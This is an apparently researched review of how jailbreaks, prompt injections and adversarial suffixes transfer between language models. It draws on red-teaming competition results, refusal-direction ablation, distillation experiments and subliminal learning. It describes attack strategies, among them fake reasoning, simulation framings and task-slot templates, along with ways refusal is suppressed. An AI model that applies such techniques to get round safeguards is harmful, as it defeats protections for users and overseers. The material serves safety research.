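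The general idea behind the template seems to matter less than its execution. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, with about four per attempt. Attempts that used a simulation, game or fictional frame succeeded 3.7% of the time, which is close to average, and 24 of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Success rates varied 17-fold between models, so the target matters far more than the broad type of attack.

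Some strategies may still depend on the model. Fake reasoning, written to look like the agent's own, was the most successful strategy in the competition, with a 4.3% success rate. In the reruns it succeeded 27% of the time, slightly less than the top three strategies at about 30%, possibly because reasoning formats differ between models.

### Borrowed attacks, repeats and reasoning

"Found on" is a looser term for a competition attack than for a computed suffix. The website hid the models' names, but participants could still paste a successful text into the chat with the next model. An attack recorded under Opus may therefore have first worked on Gemini. The organisers removed identical texts only within the same pairing of model and scenario, so one text can appear under two source models. When they reran it, a success on either model would count as transfer from the other, even though a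 participant had already seen it work on both.

This raises the measured transfer rates by an unknown amount. The effect is probably largest for robust source models, since people facing a model that resists nearly everything will naturally try attacks that worked elsewhere. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, so the matrix also partly reflects the habits of a few skilled people.

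Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally worked on. At least half of the attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again, about the same as for some of the weakest models. This makes the figures for transfer from Opus look more impressive, because a 60% success rate on another model may be as high as the rate for reruns on Opus. But each attack got only one run per target, so a single failure doesn't show whether the attack never works on that model or works a third of the time.

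Finally, the organisers turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies, for all but three of the models. Kimi K2 was tested both ways, and 30% of attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. Later results are mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model, gives results for the older Opus 4.8. In coding tasks, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with reasoning and 17.4% without, but in a web browser they succeeded 31.5% of the time with reasoning and 17.8% without. It's therefore hard to guess how the Arena's matrix would differ if every model had used extended reasoning.

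In most tests of closed models, filters around the models can affect the results. The Arena's organisers asked developers to switch off any such filters, so the differences between targets mostly reflect the models themselves.

### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier and larger competition on the same platform. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, compared with 3.2% in the later Arena. Gray Swan reports rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. Participants could hide instructions in data, as in the Arena, or attack the agent directly as its user. Counted per session, the average success rate was 27.1% for hidden instructions and 5.7% for direct attacks.

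The researchers kept 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models. They found the same asymmetry, in which attacks that worked on robust models generalised well to weaker ones. They suggest using transferability as a proxy for an attack's strength, which fits the threshold picture at least as well as it fits a specific shared flaw. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan, who also led the 2023 work on suffixes, says that roughly 15% to 50% of the attacks transfer to other models.

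Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were vulnerable to similar attacks. This may mean that transfer depends on more than an attack's strength, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Two equally robust models could respond alike whoever had built them, and the Claude pair may well have been about equally robust.

Borrowing may also have affected the 2025 matrix. Attacks that worked on OpenAI's o3 transferred unusually well, but o3 joined the competition late, when participants already had weeks of successful attacks to reuse. The paper notes that this may have inflated the success rate on o3. It would also make attacks on o3 appear to transfer better, since many of them would already have worked on other models.

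The 2025 data also include a template with a slot for the harmful task. It broke Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of the scenarios, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45%, and Cohere's Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B in 33% each. This is closer to strict transfer than the 63 simulation attacks were, because only the task changed. But three of the five models are from Google, and none is among the most robust.

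These attacks quickly became less effective. In 2025, ten tries were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario, including models that were not part of the competition. Anthropic has since stopped reporting results on this set because its models had resisted almost all of the attacks for several releases.

### Conversational templates

Some fluent attacks written by a language model show the same one-way pattern, and the exceptions help to test the strength account. *ContextualJailbreak*, published in May 2026, searched for fake conversations that lead up to a harmful request. The attacker sends the whole conversation at once, including replies that the target never gave. The paper tested templates found on each of four open-weight models by replaying them on the others. The table orders the models from least to most robust, by their average over five kinds of attack.

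| Templates found on | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Templates from weaker models rarely worked on gpt-oss-120B, while its own templates worked on the others between 46% and 72% of the time. But the strength of the attacks doesn't explain all the results. If it did, success rates in every column would rise from top to bottom as the source models become more robust, and they do so only in the last column. On Qwen3-8B they fall from 92% to 70%, and Llama 3.1 70B was least vulnerable to templates from the most robust source. The two gpt-oss models, both from OpenAI, were each other's best source. Templates seem to carry some features of the model they came from, and those features help most on closely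 related models.

The rates on Qwen3-8B need the usual caution about baselines, since that model answered about a third of the harmful requests without any attack.

The same study's 40 best conversations from gpt-oss-120B mostly failed on two Claude models, but they worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Suffixes computed on open models had almost no effect on GPT-5, but an open model can evidently supply other kinds of attack that work on it. Being related to OpenAI's open model can't be the main reason GPT-5 was vulnerable, since the conversations worked equally often on Google's model. One weakness of the test is that gpt-oss-120B also judged the replies, so its standard for a harmful answer affected both the search and the score.

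### Later rounds and trained attackers

Gray Swan ran another round of its competition in early 2026, with 28 new scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports results on 1,130 attacks from that round, selected because they transferred well. Even so, a single attempt succeeded only 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1% on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 16.5% on Muse Spark, 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna. All the models used extended reasoning. The card marks only Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable, because participants had attacked it directly, so the other figures presumably measure transfer to models the participants had not attacked.

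Anthropic made the comparison and developed the winning model, but it ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some. Anthropic had also received the attacks on its models from the earlier Arena, and its later models may have learned from them. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, success also seems to depend on the scenario. If each of 15 tries had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, as expected if successes are concentrated in the easier scenarios.

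Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now lists 19 of these challenges and 8.5 million conversations. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company reopened the Arena in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents.

Skill at writing attacks can also transfer. In September 2026, *Climbing the Hill* showed that an attacking model trained against one frontier model could succeed against six others without further training. Anthropic uses a similar tool from Gray Swan, called Shade, which trains against earlier models and then attacks the newest ones in the same 40 coding scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning, and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, it succeeded in 7.0% of attempts, and at least once in 23 scenarios. Shade's training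 may explain some of that difference if it included Opus 4.8.

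## Why can one text mislead two separately trained models?

Two models can respond in the same way to the same text even if their weights have almost nothing in common. If they learned from similar data, they probably react to many of the same patterns, and a text that exploits one of those patterns can mislead both. Researchers developed this explanation for image classifiers, and there is less evidence for it in language models. The explanation also doesn't predict well which texts will transfer.

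### Fragile features

A classifier learns to use any pattern that helps it predict the right label, including patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker changes every image slightly, in the most damaging way allowed. The shape of a cat's ears is probably robust. A faint texture might predict "cat" nearly as well, but an attacker could reverse it without anyone noticing.

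If such fragile features are part of the data, two networks trained on separate samples will tend to learn the same ones, and an image altered to reverse them will mislead both. This would explain why some of the digits that Szegedy and colleagues distorted to fool one network also fooled another trained on a different half of the data.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image until a standard network put it in a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The second network should have learned nothing useful if the alterations were noise peculiar to the first, but it classified 63.3% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, compared with 95.3% after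 normal training. In a harsher version, all images in each class got the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

The link between fragile features and transfer is a correlation. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned more from them were also easier to mislead with attacks from the original network. They don't claim that fragile features cause every adversarial example. They cite a set of adversarial examples that another researcher designed not to transfer, and that set was useless for training a classifier.

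### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect should carry over. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, which is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and let ĝ be the same gradient for the source. An attacker who can change the input by a distance of at most ε, and who has only the source, moves it along ĝ. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the target's loss rises by

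ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would have moved along g and raised the loss by ε‖g‖. The share that carries over is therefore cos θ. If the gradients are 60 degrees apart, the transferred attack does half as much damage.

In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks did transfer better between models with better-aligned gradients. The formula also allows transfer to be asymmetric, because the cosine is the same in both directions but ‖g‖ can differ, so the same attack does more damage to a target whose loss rises steeply. A third factor was how much the source's loss changed when the researchers retrained the source on a different sample. Simpler, more heavily regularised sources varied less and usually produced attacks that transferred better, even with only a fifth of the training data.

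These results are harder to apply to text, because an attacker can't change a token by a small amount.

### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models that take both images and text, and found that adversarial images mostly did not transfer between them. Transfer had seemed likely because adversarial images had already transferred between classifiers, and adversarial suffixes between some language models.

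Researchers adjusted the pixels of an image until one model, the source, gave useful answers to harmful requests. This always worked on the source, and a single image worked for many requests. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models worked on all eight and took about as many steps as an attack on one, but it failed on every model outside the group.

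Only near-copies of the source model were vulnerable. For some copies that had started from the same parameters and seen extra training data, the image raised the score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. When the researchers trained the source for three passes through its data instead of one, the score under attack fell to about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack. Images optimised on eight near-copies transferred strongly to a ninth, except when the ninth was a model that its developers had trained in two stages, beginning with the connector alone. The connector is a small network that converts the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can use.

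Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search may have had too many possible inputs to choose from. A 20-token suffix has roughly 10^100 possibilities, while an image of the size they used has about 10^2,000,000. With that many, a search can find an image that works on eight source models without exploiting anything a ninth shares.

### The same function in different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its representation, the vector of internal activations that encodes the input.

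Their argument starts with a simple network. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x) with H numbers, then computes its output as f(x) = w·φ(x), where the vector w is called the readout. Now take a rotation Q and build a second network whose representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and whose readout is Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x).

The two networks give the same output for every input, although their internal numbers may look completely different. If an attacker changes x to x + δ, both networks produce the same new output, so the attack transfers perfectly.

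Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. The most damaging δ of length ε points along w, and changes the first output by ε‖w‖. Its effect on the second network is R times as large, where

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖².

This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It equals 1 only if the rotation leaves the readout unchanged (Qw = w).

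If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. R itself averages zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average of |R| is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, a common value in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 0.012, so the second network's output moves on average about 1.2% as far as the first's.

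This average halves each time H quadruples, but the chance of a strong effect falls much faster. The probability that |R| is at least t is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is less than three in a billion for t = 0.1 and H = 4,096. According to a heading in the paper, the harm itself falls exponentially with H, but the formulas show this only for the chance of strong transfer.

The result also fits Demontis and colleagues' formula. The two networks have identical gradients with respect to the input, so the cosine between them is 1. But their gradients with respect to the representation are w and Qᵀw, which are almost perpendicular when H is large.

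### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to an image's pixels worked about as well on new networks as on those they were optimised against, or slightly less well. Changes to a network's internal activations worked on the networks they were optimised against but rarely on others. The exceptions were mostly in the first layer, where the networks' representations had probably diverged least. Optimising against up to seven networks at once didn't help.

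For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are lists of learned vectors that enter the model where word vectors normally go and don't have to correspond to any text. They tested 80-vector prompts on eight models, in three groups whose members shared the same H. The attacks often worked on the source model, though results varied greatly between runs, and they rarely increased harmful answers on other models. The attacks did transfer, often at full strength, among 13 versions of one small Llama model (the original and checkpoints from three fine-tuning runs). When two of these versions processed the same text, the average cosine similarity between their representations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

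Finally, they used GCG to optimise text suffixes on 16 vision-language models from Schaeffer and colleagues' main suite. They optimised each suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14, without any image. The same suffix could succeed every time on one target and never on another. Success was often higher when the target's language model came from the same family as the source's, so some of this transfer was between related models.

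These results show that text can transfer where images failed, but they don't fully explain why. An image is also an input, and the same image would mislead any two models that computed the same function. To apply their argument, Gupta and colleagues have to treat an image as closer to a change in the language model's representation than to an input, because each model's connector translates images in its own way. They have some evidence for this. Just after the connector, no two models represented the same images similarly. When the researchers skipped the connector and optimised the vectors the language model receives, the attacks transferred.

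That last result is also evidence that excess freedom isn't the whole explanation, since the search could still adjust a very large number of values. The soft prompts can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a soft prompt contains 327,680 adjustable numbers at H = 4,096 and failure would be expected under either one.

The connector can't explain every failure. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study that found poor transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. They suggest that these models also represent images differently, but did not test this. They also list image attacks that did transfer, including some that changed the meaning of the picture and others that sought particular outputs rather than a general jailbreak.

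### What identical functions leave out

Real models compute different functions. If they computed the same one, every text attack would transfer fully in both directions, but Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks transferred far more often from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. The proof explains how a text attack can transfer between models whose internal numbers don't match, but not how quickly transfer declines as their functions diverge. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

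*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves that models whose features differ only by a rotation share the same best input attacks. It also tests networks trained from different random starting points. When all the features in the training data were correlated, the networks arranged them similarly and attacks transferred 98% of the time. The rate was 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. So input attacks can fail to transfer if the data leave each network free to arrange its features differently.

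Language models are also alike in that their developers train them to refuse some requests. An attacker therefore needs a text that weakens refusal in both models, even if refusal works differently inside each.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and each of several token positions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate examples while changing little else.

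They then erased the direction by removing each activation vector's component along it, replacing x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The models then answered many harmful requests they had refused before. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

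In some models, the direction does not fully control refusal. When the researchers permanently edited it out of Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of requests, but to only 22.6% when the developer's default instructions were included. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though adding any of them has similar effects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

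Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial suffix on one small Qwen model. The suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to refusal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A single example can't show that suffixes generally work this way.

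### Which suffixes carry over

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to compute 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of their results therefore concern suffixes that carry over from one request to another on the same model. They call this transfer too.

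They measured three properties. Let v be the refusal direction, a the model's activations for the request alone, and a′ its activations with the suffix added.

- Refusal connectivity, a·v, is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction by itself.
- Suffix push, a·v − a′·v, is how far the suffix reduces that activity.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v.

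The table shows how each property is associated with success in a regression that includes all three and their interactions. Each number is the change in the log-odds of success associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that property.

| Suffixes and target | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, same model | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B, same model | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
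| Llama 2 7B, same model | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, same model | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| From Llama 3.2 to Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| From Qwen to Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor within a single model. With the other properties at their averages, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift is less dependable because its effect changes sign between models. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests accounts for less than 5% of the variation on any model.

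How often suffixes carry over to new requests also varies between models. *AnchorRep* reports a rate of 58% on Mistral-7B, but under 1% on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-7B. The paper attributes the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training. That can't be the whole reason, since Vicuna is also easy to jailbreak.

There is much less evidence on transfer between models. It covers only Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more robust model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Qwen's suffixes succeeded too rarely for any property to be statistically significant. If the researchers measured push inside the target, as seems likely, the results from Llama 3.2 to Qwen show that successful suffixes suppressed refusal in Qwen. They don't explain why suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 had that effect.

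Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these properties changes success. First, they had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times. Rephrasings that activated the refusal direction more tended to be harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewording changes other things about a request too, especially here, because the instructions allowed hypothetical framings.

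In a second, more direct test, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suffix push and tried six weights for it on Llama 3.2. The best weight raised the success rate across requests from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 combinations, while two lowered it. A similar reward for orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65% at best, but in only 2,000 combinations, and the largest weights nearly eliminated success. Picking the best of six settings probably exaggerates both gains.

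Neither test measured transfer to another model. The closest evidence comes from IRIS, the GCG variant that also suppresses the source model's refusal signal. Its suffixes transferred more often to the closed models of 2024. This suggests that some token strings weaken refusal in several models, but it's still unclear what those models share that makes them respond to the same string.

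## Do shared data, architecture and training make models fail alike?

Shared data, architecture and training probably do make models fail alike, but the evidence is much better for some kinds of sharing than for others. Attacks transfer best between a model and its fine-tuned versions. Training one model on another's answers also seems to make the two fail on more of the same attacks. There is very little direct evidence about pre-training data or architecture, because models that share one usually share the other.

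Zou and colleagues suspected in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was an easy target for suffixes developed on Vicuna because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies. Their results only weakly support this, since the better of two such suffixes did almost as well on Google's PaLM 2, though with more tries at each prompt. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also differ in many ways, so isolating the effect of ChatGPT's replies would take an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

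### Measuring how similar two models are

Angell and colleagues first tested whether the transfer of attacks between models correlated with how similar the models' representations were. They ran the same 10,329 adversarial prompts on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

They measured similarity on harmless instructions only, about 10,000 of them according to Angell (2026), a talk about the work. For each instruction, they recorded a model's activations at the last token, in a layer between the middle and the end of the network, and found the 100 other instructions whose activations were closest. The similarity of two models is the share of these neighbours that they have in common, averaged over all instructions.

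Here is a tiny invented example, in which each model represents a prompt by a single number and only the nearest neighbour counts.

| Prompt | Number in X | Nearest in X | Number in Y | Nearest in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie recipe | 0 | Pie poem | 0 | Pie poem |
| Pie poem | 1 | Pie recipe | 2 | Rain poem |
| Rain poem | 3 | Rain forecast | 3 | Pie poem |
| Rain forecast | 4 | Rain poem | 5 | Rain poem |

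X groups the prompts by subject, while Y puts the two poems together. Two of the four prompts have the same nearest neighbour in both, so the similarity is 0.5. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours each, two unrelated arrangements would share about 1% of neighbours by chance.

Changing the sign of every number in Y leaves the distances between them the same, so every prompt keeps its neighbour. Rotating a model's activations also preserves the distances between them. Neighbour overlap is therefore compatible with the proof by Gupta and colleagues that a text attack can transfer perfectly between two networks whose internal numbers don't match. Their two networks would have an overlap of 1, even if a direct comparison of their activations showed no similarity.

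The measure comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), which proposes that models converge on similar representations as they become more capable, despite differences in architecture and training. If so, the strongest models might come to share weaknesses even if they were developed independently.

Angell describes the correlation between similarity and transfer as loose. None of the highly similar pairs of models had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs transferred well. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The most similar pairs tended to come from the same family, and models in a family may share training data or be trained on one another's outputs. The correlation can't show which of these matters.

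The transfer score in this analysis was also symmetric, with one value for each pair of models, so it isn't the rate at which attacks on one model work on the other. Neighbour overlap is symmetric too, so it can't explain why attacks transfer more easily from robust models to weak ones than the other way. The paper's second predictor, how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model, is more likely to explain this.

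A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model afterwards would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond to harmful ones very differently. Angell replied that using harmless prompts makes the test harder, so a correlation is more impressive. That's fair, but the listener's example still shows that two models can have a high overlap and very different defences.

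### Training on a teacher's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by using distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). In each of three pairs of models, the student trained for one pass on its teacher's answers, all to harmless instructions. The students also trained on 5,120 refusals they had written themselves. Without these refusals, according to Angell, the fine-tuning would have destroyed their safety training.

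Similarity rose in all three pairs, mostly early in training. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came when Qwen 2.5 14B learned from a larger Gemma 2 model. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs among the original 20 models scored above 0.5. Distilling Llama 3 8B into a 3B model from the same family left their similarity almost unchanged.

The researchers then selected the prompts from their fixed set that worked well on the student and measured how well those prompts worked on the teacher. This transfer score rose during distillation in every pair. The prompts and the teacher did not change, so the rise can only have come from a change in which prompts worked on the student.

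Distillation could raise the rate at which jailbreaks transfer from student to teacher without making any attack more effective. AIM, an old role-play prompt in which the model acts as an amoral chatbot, had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was weak against its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation, the student resisted AIM much better. Suppose that 1,000 prompts work on the student before distillation, including 300 that use AIM, and that none of those 300 work on the teacher but 140 of the other 700 do. The transfer rate is 14%. If the student then learns to resist the 300 AIM prompts, the rate rises to 140 out of 700, or 20%. The two models now fail more alike, but the attacker has gained only a better way to predict which prompts will work on the teacher.

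A second experiment is stronger evidence of a threat. The researchers ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes found after distillation transferred to the teacher more often in all three pairs. Angell describes the relative gain as marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% for the next, and larger still for the biggest. However, the researchers used the best checkpoint from each distillation run, which would exaggerate the gains if they chose it by its transfer rate.

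Neither experiment seems to include a control with an unrelated teacher. If suffixes optimized on a student trained on Gemma's answers transferred better to both Gemma and Llama, a general effect of fine-tuning, such as a change in how well GCG works on the student, would be a more likely cause than similarity to Gemma. A listener raised the same issue about the student's new resistance to AIM, asking whether it came from the teacher or would have resulted from any fine-tuning. Angell answered that there might not be enough evidence to tell.

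The work later appeared at a 2026 conference under the title *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The title is a strong claim to base on three pairs of open models, each distilled with a single training setup. The results still suggest that an attacker could get a better surrogate by buying harmless answers from a closed model and training an open model on them, but the experiments did not test this on a closed model.

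### A shared starting model

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a model that someone else has released. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can download the original model but can't send messages to the fine-tuned one. The researchers computed GCG prompts on several released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each.

In every case, prompts computed on the original model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than prompts computed on an unrelated model. Differences in attack strength between source models can't fully explain this, because the source with the strongest attacks would then do best against every model's fine-tuned versions. Tan and colleagues also found that a simple linear classifier could use the original model's activations to predict which successful prompts would transfer. What makes a prompt transfer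 is therefore at least partly detectable before any fine-tuning.

*Snare* shows that a developer can deliberately stop adversarial suffixes from transferring between a model and its fine-tuned copies. Suffixes computed on three open models failed completely on copies fine-tuned to defeat suffix searches. This fine-tuning made certain rare tokens likely to be chosen by the search and ensured that suffixes containing them would usually fail. The result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning prevents transfer. When the researchers fine-tuned copies simply to refuse the same harmful requests, the success rate of AutoDAN, another suffix attack, roughly halved on two models and went from 61% to 62% on the third.

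A shared starting model is the best-supported cause of shared failures. Models derived from it inherit its architecture, pre-training data, safety training and exact weights, so it is unclear which of these matters. To find out, researchers would have to train models from scratch that differ in only one respect. They have done this for a related phenomenon, but not yet for jailbreaks.

### Subliminal learning

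Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any explicit references to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student then preferred the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not when they were initialised independently.

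They also gave a theoretical reason, which is easiest to see for a single small step. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters at the shared starting point. If the teacher's parameters have moved by a small amount Δ, its outputs have changed by about JΔ. A student at the starting point takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its parameters then move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of the two movements is

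Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it whenever the teacher's outputs have changed at all. This is true even if the training text has nothing to do with the trait. A student that started elsewhere would have a different J, and the guarantee would disappear.

Later work shows that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, including versions that differ only in their starting weights or pre-training data. They trained students on a biased teacher's numbers and control students on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in those cases, in percentage points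 of probability.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
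| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than expected by chance, including the last, where the architectures differ. But the effect is much larger when teacher and student start from the same finished model than when they share only one ingredient. Starting weights mattered more than data order in Pythia, while in OLMo sharing the data mattered slightly more than sharing the weights, so there's no simple ranking of causes even in this controlled setting.

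The effects between different models are small, which may explain why other researchers have missed them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in each direction between an OLMo and a Qwen model and concluded that no transfer occurred. The Qwen student chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials and looked for unusually strong results. In Pythia, their strongest results between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect also depends on the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found it much larger in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral.

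Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether students inherit weakened refusal, a trait closer to jailbreak vulnerability than a preference for bears. They weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by pushing their activations against the refusal direction. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts, which provided the kind of matched comparison that the Angell experiments lacked.

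At the strongest setting, the altered Qwen teacher complied with 92% of 100 harmful requests, its student with 60%, and the control student with 6%. The unaltered teacher had complied with 4%. The student therefore acquired (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's increase in compliance. For Llama 2 the share was 32%, and it was near zero until the teacher was very unsafe. The experiment didn't test pushing the activations in a random direction, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the teacher in any way. It also used plain harmful requests, not adversarial prompts. The results show that harmless text can weaken a student's refusals, at least when student and teacher are copies of the same model. They don't show that a particular attack will then work on both.

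### Architecture and post-training

The effect of architecture is hard to study because language models vary so little in it. All 20 models in the Angell study are transformers that generate text one token at a time, as are nearly all the models in the other transfer experiments. Image classifiers have more varied architectures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pre-training was strongly associated with transfer between programs that detect faked images. Shared architecture mattered more for one attack method, and shared pre-training and training data mattered more for another. If the same is true of language models, there is no general answer to whether data or architecture matters more.

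A clean test of post-training would apply the same two safety-training recipes to each of two pre-trained models, then check whether attacks transfer more between models that share a recipe or between models that share a pre-trained model. The existing evidence is less direct. Meade and colleagues trained a model to imitate Llama 2, and it copied Llama 2's refusals but not its resistance to GCG. Training a model only to copy another model's answers may therefore leave it with weaknesses the original doesn't have.

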